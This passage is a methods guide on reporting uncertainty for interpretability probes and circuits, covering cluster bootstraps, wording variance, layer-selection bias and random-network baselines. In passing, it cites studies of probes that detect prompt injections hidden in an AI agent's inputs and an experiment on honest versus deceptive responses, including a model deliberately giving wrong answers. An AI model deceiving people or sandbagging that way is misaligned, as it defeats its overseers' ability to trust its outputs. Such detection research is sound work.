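Seeds can also be the main source of variation, as Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) found in *Attribution Through the Decoder*. They compared two methods for identifying the pixels that matter to a vision model, using five networks trained from different initial weights to predict where a person was looking. For each method, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted gaze moved. When they deleted 10% of the pixels, the gaze moved an average of 1.97° further with their own method than with the other.

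Resampling the 2,996 images gave an interval of about ±0.10° around this difference. A t interval from the five networks gave ±0.58°, about six times as wide. Single images varied much more than networks did, with standard deviations of roughly 2.7° and 0.47°, but averaging over thousands of images reduced the uncertainty far more than averaging over five networks.

The narrower interval could have led to a wrong conclusion. With 80% of the pixels deleted, the average difference was −0.48°, in favour of the older method. The image bootstrap gave an interval of −0.53° to −0.42°, which excludes zero. But the standard deviation across networks was 0.94°, which gives a t interval of about −1.65° to 0.69°, and this includes zero. With 70% deleted, the image interval also excluded zero in an earlier analysis of three networks, but included it after two more networks were added.

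Bin Zaqy and Bent retrained the whole vision model, so their result is better evidence about the effect of a model's training seed than about a probe's. All 2,996 images showed the same person, so neither interval covers variation between people, which could be larger than either.

### The cluster bootstrap

For a simple average such as accuracy, Miller thinks the formulas above are enough and bootstrapping is unnecessary. AUROC compares pairs of texts, so bootstrapping is often easier than using a formula. The bootstrap should resample whole contents, each with all its paraphrases, because resampling individual texts would treat paraphrases of one fact as independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model results, includes a function that resamples whole clusters.

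With the trained probe held fixed, the procedure for the invented dataset is:

1. Score all 600 test texts once.
2. Draw 50 facts at random from the 50 test facts, with replacement, so that some facts appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Include all twelve texts for each draw. A fact drawn twice contributes 24 texts.
4. Calculate the accuracy or AUROC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

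This interval covers the choice of test facts for one particular probe. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) used the method for a probe that detects malicious instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads. It treated each of 20 multi-step test runs as a cluster and drew 1,000 resamples. The paper states that the interval leaves out uncertainty from the training split, the probe's training, the pool of attack templates and the choice of diagnostic tests.

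To include the training data and the seed, the researcher has to retrain the probe inside the loop:

1. Divide the facts into training and test sets before any resampling.
2. Draw 50 of the 50 training facts with replacement, and include every text about each one.
3. Train a new probe on them with a new seed. If the original procedure tuned a setting such as the penalty strength, tune it again here.
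4. Draw 50 of the 50 test facts with replacement, and score their texts with the new probe.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 1,000 times.

This interval describes the training procedure rather than a single probe. The division in step 1 must come first, or copies of the same fact could end up in both the training and test sets.

Retraining also lowers the scores a little, because each resample contains on average only 32 different training facts. The percentiles may therefore be centred below the original result. One solution is to keep the original accuracy as the estimate and extend the interval by 1.96 standard deviations of the resampled results on either side. That interval may be slightly too wide, since probes trained on fewer distinct facts tend to vary more.

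Cross-validation can make it unclear which procedure a researcher used. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports the mean score over five folds for one of its probes, but computes the interval by resampling the pooled predictions for all 2,000 sentences. Those predictions came from five separately trained probes, and the bootstrap didn't retrain any of them. For AUROC, pooling can also shift the result, because it compares scores from different probes, and those scores may be on different scales.

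Resampling facts still leaves the wordings fixed. When every fact appears in every wording, two-way clustering can include both:

V = V_content + V_wording − V_both

V_content, V_wording and V_both are the variances from clustering by fact, by wording, and by each combination of fact and wording. Subtracting V_both avoids counting twice the variation that V_content and V_wording share. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used two-way clustering on survey answers that combined 116 questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles. Its large effects survived the correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

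### Six wordings are too few to resample

The two-way formula and the bootstrap both work badly when one source has only six units. Bootstrapping six wordings gives a standard error that is, on average, √(5/6) = 0.91 times the correct value. The bootstrap percentiles also correspond to a multiplier of about 1.96, but the t multiplier for six values is 2.57. Together, these errors make the wording interval about 30% too narrow. For the 20 agent runs in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, the same calculation gives an interval about 9% too narrow.

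A bigger problem is that resampling can't produce a wording the researcher never wrote. If the probe fails on one in ten possible wordings, there is a 53% chance that it works on all six the researcher wrote. The probe would then look robust in every resample.

Six wordings can be too few to give a useful interval. The probe described earlier got every text right in four wordings but only 55% in the other two. Its accuracies have a standard deviation of 23 points, so a t interval for their mean would run from 61% to an impossible 109%. It's better to print the six accuracies beside the interval, since they show that the wordings fall into two groups. Testing more wordings from each group could then show what separates them.

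### Perfect scores

If a probe labels all 600 test texts correctly, every bootstrap resample also has 100% accuracy, so the interval has zero width. The normal formula also gives a zero-width interval, because the estimated variance is zero. Both intervals are too narrow, because the probe could still fail on facts outside the 50 tested.

If a share q of all facts caused at least one error, the chance of finding no such fact in a sample of 50 would be (1 − q)⁵⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives q = 5.8%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the probe makes errors on fewer than 5.8% of facts in these wordings. Treating the 600 texts as independent would give a misleadingly low limit of 0.5%. The English sentiment probe on Gemma 4 E4B had an accuracy of 1.000 but covered only 15 test topics, for which the limit is 18%.

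Scores near 100% cause a related problem for agreement between probes. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, bootstrapped a version of Cohen's kappa that measures whether two classifiers make errors on the same items. If only one classifier has no errors in a resample, kappa is zero, and if neither has any, kappa is undefined. With few items and accuracies close to 100%, such resamples are common enough to pull the estimate below its true value. In their simulations, even 400 items gave a 95% interval about 0.2 wide. A paraphrase split-half that compares the errors of two accurate probes will have the same problem.

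### Comparing two probes

Whether the intervals of two probes overlap is a poor test of whether one probe is better. Both usually score the same texts, so a difficult set of facts lowers both results. The comparison should therefore use the difference between the probes on each fact. Its standard error is

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two probes' average scores on each fact. Suppose both probes have a standard error of 3.0 points and r = 0.8. The interval for their difference is ±3.7 points, compared with ±8.3 if the researcher ignored the pairing. A difference of five points would be clear in the first analysis and inconclusive in the second.

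*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a comparable example for language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, a difference in scores must reach about 12 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging repeated answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps because the same problems tend to be hard for two similar models, so most of the noise left after pairing comes from randomness in their answers. For probes, the equivalent is to average the scores from several seeds.

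Repeated answers to the same questions can't show how the result would change with other questions. In another of Wang's examples, two models answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 questions correctly and never change an answer. Repeating the test would always give a two-point lead, but each model's number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100 questions.

A paired bootstrap can handle more complicated differences. One experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tested whether a change in response format affects two probes differently. The experimenter trained both on 287 role-playing responses labelled as honest or deceptive. One used activations averaged over the whole response, while the other used only the final four tokens. The test set had 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, including some from a model deliberately giving wrong answers. Each response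 also had a second version that stated the same answer in a fixed sentence, without the original reasoning.

| Activations averaged over | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differed by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Each of the 10,000 resamples used the same draw of 912 responses for all four AUROCs, which preserved the pairing. The result is strong evidence that the effect of the fixed sentence depended on how the experimenter averaged the tokens. Both probes ranked honest responses above deceptive ones in the fixed format, so the result doesn't show that either probe worked well.

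This interval covers only the sampling of test responses. The bootstrap didn't retrain the probes, and the experiment used one model and one fixed sentence, so the difference could be much larger or smaller with another sentence. After the experimenter corrected a mistake in how the code built the training responses, the difference was 0.395. The test set had another weakness: the dataset a question came from predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The same pattern appeared within each dataset, but some of those groups were very small.

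### Bands for accuracy by layer

Researchers often plot a probe's accuracy at every layer with a shaded band around the curve. A pointwise band, which has a separate 95% interval at each layer, is suitable if the researcher chose one layer in advance. Across 32 layers, however, an average of 1.6 intervals will miss the true value. If the layers' errors were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 81%.

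A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. The simplest version uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% error rate by 32. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.16. With a standard error of 3.0 points at every layer, the band widens from ±5.9 to ±9.5 points.

Bonferroni makes the band wider than necessary when layers have similar errors, as they usually do when every probe scores the same texts. A cluster bootstrap can take this into account:

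1. Draw test facts with replacement, and use the same draw for all 32 layers.
2. At each layer, divide the change from the original accuracy by that layer's standard error, and ignore the sign.
3. Record the largest of the 32 values.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the multiplier for every layer.

The multiplier would be about 1.96 if all the layers rose and fell together, and close to the Bonferroni value if they were independent. A layer with 100% accuracy has an estimated standard error of zero, so it needs separate treatment.

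The band also doesn't directly test whether one layer is better than another. That requires paired differences between layers, with a correction for the number of comparisons. *evalci* offers Holm's method, which tests the smallest p-value as strictly as Bonferroni does and relaxes the threshold for each one after it. It applies the correction to all the comparisons, including those a researcher might have left out of a report.

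### Choosing the layer on separate data

The highest point on an accuracy curve tends to overstate performance for the same reason that the best of several seeds does. Suppose all 32 layers have the same true accuracy and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.0 points. With independent errors, the best layer would appear 6.2 points better than it is. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the bias is about 2 points. A simultaneous band allows for uncertainty at the peak, but it doesn't correct this bias in the reported accuracy.

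The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of contents and report its score on another. Three studies checked how much this matters and got different results.

- *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of electrical brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the model's output turned out to be worse.
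- *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model. For each test fold, it chose the layer with the best accuracy on the other two folds. The ordinary peak was higher by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.
- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose the best direction at each layer on one held-out split and reported its score on another. The best layer stayed the same in all but one case, where the lead was only 0.002 AUROC.

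The bias tends to be larger when the test set is small or the curve is noisy, and smaller when many layers perform almost equally well on thousands of texts. Even a peak that remains after separate selection may not come from what the model learned. In the brain-recording study, one intermediate layer kept a lead of 0.202, but a version of the model with random weights produced a similar curve.

Choices other than layer can also create this bias. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested 24 combinations of probe type, input features and layer, with AUROCs from 0.810 to 0.972. The best linear probe on a single layer scored 0.972, and the best on three adjacent layers scored 0.971. Their averages over four positions in the model were further apart, at 0.964 and 0.956, and the three-layer probes varied more.

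Keeping related texts in the same fold does not remove the bias. For example, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* did this but had no separate data for choosing its layer. Bajwa and Poesio instead chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set, keeping paired texts together and without using the evaluation sets. They used mean-difference probes for this step because those are quick to compute. In the Llama experiment on response formats, the experimenter similarly used a different Llama model to choose a window of the final four tokens, and fixed the main comparison before testing the new model.

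In the invented dataset, the researcher can choose the layer by cross-validation on the 50 training facts, then score the 50 test facts once at that layer. The resulting interval applies to the chosen layer. If the claim is about the whole procedure, the researcher should choose the layer again in each resample of the retraining bootstrap. Different resamples may select different layers, and the researcher can report how often each was selected. If 35% of resamples select layer 18 and the rest select other layers between 16 and 20, the data support a claim about the middle of the model but not about layer 18 specifically.

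## Why report intervals rather than single numbers

Probe papers usually use scores to argue that one layer is the best, that one model encodes something more clearly than another, or that a probe does better than chance. Single numbers can make these comparisons look settled when the data don't settle them.

### "Layer 18 is best"

Suppose probes on the invented dataset score 85% at layer 18 and 84% at layer 17, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +4 points. Layer 18 could be two points worse on other facts, so the data don't identify the better layer even though layer 18 scored higher. They don't show that the layers are equal either, only that a gap of more than four points is unlikely, which may be all that someone choosing a layer needs to know.

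Choosing the layer on the test data can bias the result enough to reverse a comparison. In one example from *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, an intermediate layer chosen this way seemed to beat the model's output by 0.006, but the layer chosen on validation data scored 0.139 below the output. Intermediate layers kept a real advantage in 11 of the 36 comparisons.

The bias can also be tiny. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which combines probes from several layers, estimated it at 0.010 or less using nested cross-validation, where the test fold plays no part in choosing settings. *The Confidence Manifold* reports no bias from tuning, but the search it describes covered only the number of dimensions the probe used. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.905 when that number was chosen by nested cross-validation and 0.910 when it was fixed at eight. This comparison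 can't show whether the choice of layer inflated the score.

### "Model A encodes this more than model B"

Suppose probes on models A and B average 85% and 82% across six wordings. A leads by 8 points on each of three wordings and trails by 2 points on each of the other three. Treating the six differences as a sample of wordings gives a 95% interval of −2.7 to 8.7 points for A's average lead. A researcher who wrote more sentences like those in the second group could have found B ahead.

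Wang gives another reason to report an interval for the difference between two models, not just for each model. Some pairs of models may behave much more alike than others, so one error bar per model can't be right for every pair. Miller recommends publishing pairwise differences, with their standard errors and the correlations between the models' scores.

The evaluation procedure can also affect a comparison. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. One language model describes each feature, and another tests how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Researchers use the scores to compare SAE designs. For one type of score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less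 than 7%.

That 59% describes scores for single features. A comparison of designs averages over roughly 250 features, so much of the noise from the draw should average out. The draw matters more when picking the best features. On three of the four types of score, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as often as chance would predict, or less. The choice of text collection could affect even the averages. Across four collections, the average for the same type of score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Probe scores don't depend on a language model's descriptions, so they may vary less.

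### "The probe is above chance"

Suppose a probe labels 336 of the 600 test texts correctly, an accuracy of 56%. Treating the texts as independent gives an interval of 52% to 60%, which excludes 50%. But there are twelve texts about each fact, and allowing for the intraclass correlation of 0.3 used earlier widens the interval to 48% to 64%. This includes 50%, so the probe may be doing no better than guessing.

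*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Even an interval well above 50% may rest on the wrong comparison, because guessing is a very weak competitor. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with a floor, which is the score a predictor can reach from simple features of the input alone. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's share of it is

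(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes that predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. The scores are R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that a probe predicts. For places around the world, short strings of letters from the names gave a floor of 0.61, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The probe on the 7B model scored 0.22 and the one on the 70B model scored 0.36, which is well above zero but inside the floor's interval. Borough names and numbers in the place names could therefore explain the 70B model's score as well as a map of the city inside the model could.

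A text-classifier baseline can also strengthen a claim about a probe. Garg found that a text classifier trained on statements comparing two numbers scored 0.97 to 0.99 on statements of the same kind, so a similar score from a truth probe is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. The same classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97.

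A model may still have the information even if a probe only matches the floor. In another comparison, probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status did no better than a classifier that read the conversation. The users were role-played characters, written to reveal those attributes. Garg notes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes.

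### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which made many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

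The remedy it proposes for probes is to repeat the whole analysis on B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random versions on which the probe scores at least as well as on the trained network. The experimenters ran this test with 100 random versions of BERT, an early language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Probes can work on random networks because the activations still depend on which words are in the text.

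Some findings pass the test. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the trained input embeddings, which represent tokens before the first layer, already predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the random layers.

The paper also stresses that layers that fail the test can still contain information about parts of speech. The test measures what training added beyond the information that random layers preserve. In the sentiment experiment, the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger study might detect it.

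The paper distinguishes four faults, and intervals address only one of them, noise in the estimate. Random networks help with a second, measuring something other than what the claim is about. The other two are explanations that fit badly and incompatible explanations that fit equally well. If two probe directions are equally accurate, a narrower interval around that accuracy won't show which one the model uses.

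### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), three of the same authors, tested the stability of another kind of interpretability result, circuits, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Circuits are small sets of connected parts that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour.

To find a circuit, researchers run the model on an input but replace the value passing along one connection with its value from an altered input. The change in the output is that connection's score. They average each connection's scores over a dataset and select a small set of important connections. Exact scores require many runs, so most of the experiments used faster estimates based on gradients.

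The study covered GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Ana". The others were to make a verb agree with its subject and to give a year later than the one in the prompt.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets drawn from the original examples, on newly generated datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26 = 0.54. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

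| Change to the data | Overlap, published average | Overlap, matched cases | Error, published average | Error, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The published averages aren't directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb task. So the matched columns average only the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three changes. Leaving out the verb task nearly removes the difference in error between new datasets and paraphrases. It also lowers the bootstrap overlap, partly because the GPT-2 circuits for verbs matched perfectly. That perfect match means little, because those circuits seem to have only one connection.

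Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits depend more on the sample of examples than on the wording of prompts. On the "Ana and Ben" task, circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had an average error of 0.69 in the bootstrap, 0.22 with new datasets and 0.18 with paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues link the high bootstrap error to resampling, but they also report an error of 0.69 for a circuit found with similar settings on the original examples, without resampling. Something about the original dataset probably caused the high error and may also have reduced the overlap.

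Part of the instability arises before anyone selects a circuit, because connection scores vary across inputs. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was about half the mean. With the fast estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The search settings also mattered. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two combinations of settings gave circuits with almost the same error (0.19 and 0.20) but an overlap of only 0.086. Still, the circuits were far from arbitrary. Across 330 GPT-2 circuits found with different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared, and one appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

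Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits and the relative variation in the circuits' error under bootstrap resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. In their own bootstrap results, only the GPT-2 circuits for verbs meet this standard. They also recommend testing other search settings and varying how much the altered inputs differ from the originals.

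Much of this advice applies to probes. Researchers can repeat the whole procedure on resampled data and compare the directions as well as the scores, since scores can stay stable while the direction changes, just as they can while a circuit changes. They can also report which settings change the result.

The numbers for circuits don't apply directly to probes. Selecting a circuit involves a cutoff, so a tiny change in a connection's score can remove that connection completely, whereas a probe's weights can change by small amounts. The 0.8 threshold would also be too lenient for the cosine between a bootstrapped probe direction and the original, because noise alone can produce a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8. The high overlap between circuits from paraphrased prompts doesn't show that probes are robust to paraphrase.

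### Objections to intervals

An interval can make a result look more reliable than it is because it covers only the sources of variation that the researcher included. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), for example, warns that its probe intervals leave out variation from refitting the probes, choosing the folds, training the model checkpoints, choosing the judge and selecting the layer.

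Intervals on the same chart may describe different things. In a chart by Kramár and colleagues, the intervals for probes show how the result could change if they drew another 100 seeds and kept the best, while the intervals for language models show the uncertainty from a limited test set. They explain the difference, but a reader who missed the explanation could easily compare the widths. This ambiguity is a good reason to label intervals, but it doesn't justify reporting a single number instead, because that number depends on all the same choices and gives no sign of their effect.

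The objection that paraphrases aren't a random sample is harder to answer. No one has a list of every way to state a fact to sample from, and six sentences by the same writer may be unusually similar. The safest response is to hold the wordings fixed, resample only the contents and limit the claim to those wordings. A researcher who wants a broader claim can define a procedure for producing wordings, such as a fixed instruction to a paraphrasing model, and draw new ones from it. The interval then applies to wordings from that procedure, but not necessarily to the ways people write.

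Retraining a linear probe usually takes little computing time. Most of the computation goes into running the language model, and the researcher can save the activations and reuse them. For the 1,200 texts in the invented dataset, the activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 20 megabytes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

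Randomly rotating the activations at the layer under study has been suggested as a substitute that takes less compute, but it wouldn't work for many linear probes. If the probe reads that layer and has the usual penalty on |w|², its weights rotate with the activations and its scores stay the same. Compute is a stronger objection when the claim requires retraining the language model, and the researcher may then have to limit the claim to the one model tested.

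With a very large test set, the interval may be too narrow to matter. An accuracy of 85% on 100,000 independent texts has an interval of ±0.2 points. If the claim concerns only one trained probe and one source of texts, it is then enough to report the accuracy and the number of texts. For a broader claim, the uncertainty from wordings and seeds remains.

A table of results by wording can be more useful than one interval, as it was for the probe that failed on two of the six wordings. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes a similar point about studies with few groups, where the results for individual test folds are often more informative than a narrow interval calculated as if every row were independent. But the entries in the table are also uncertain: with 100 texts per wording, a score of 85% has an interval of at least ±7 points. It is usually best to print the table with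 these intervals, because without them readers might look for a linguistic explanation of a difference between 88% and 82% that is only noise.

### When to keep settings separate

Each protocol, meaning a setting specified as part of a result, needs its own result rather than one wide interval covering them all. If a probe is 90% accurate at the final token and 70% accurate on token averages, the combined figure of 80% doesn't help someone who has to choose one method. Wording also counts as a protocol when the claim is about a particular kind of wording, such as negated statements.

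Different text sources can count as different protocols or as replicates. van der Ben and colleagues note that an SAE feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it responds to a specialised topic. In that case, averaging the two scores would hide the specialisation. But the highest-scoring features also differed between Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a much less likely explanation. van der Ben and colleagues attribute that difference to sampling noise, which an interval should include.

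Reporting conditions separately also makes it possible to explain differences between them. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. The probe's R² was 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data where measurement noise mattered more. The average, 0.52, describes neither case. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom was 78% on the familiar data and 82% on the noisier data. Most of the drop therefore came from the data rather than from a worse representation in the model.

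### What to report beside an interval

Readers need four pieces of information to interpret an interval.

| Information | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit resampled | Whole facts, each with its twelve texts | Resampling single texts could make the interval half as wide |
| What stayed fixed | The trained probe, its training facts and the wordings | The interval leaves out variation from these sources |
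| Numbers of contents, wordings and seeds | 50 test facts, six wordings, one seed | "600 texts" would hide how few facts and wordings there were |
| How the researcher chose the layer | Cross-validation on the training facts, among 32 layers | Choosing on the test facts would inflate the score |

The last item can be brief. For example, Bajwa and Poesio specify the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, so readers also know how they broke ties. If a researcher tuned other settings, the report should list the options for those too.

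For the invented dataset, all of this fits in a short paragraph:

> The probe's accuracy was 85% on the final token at layer 18 (95% interval 79% to 91%). We computed the interval by resampling the 50 test facts, keeping all twelve texts about each fact together. We kept the six wordings, the 50 training facts and the trained probe (one seed) fixed. We chose the layer from 32 candidates by cross-validation on the training facts.
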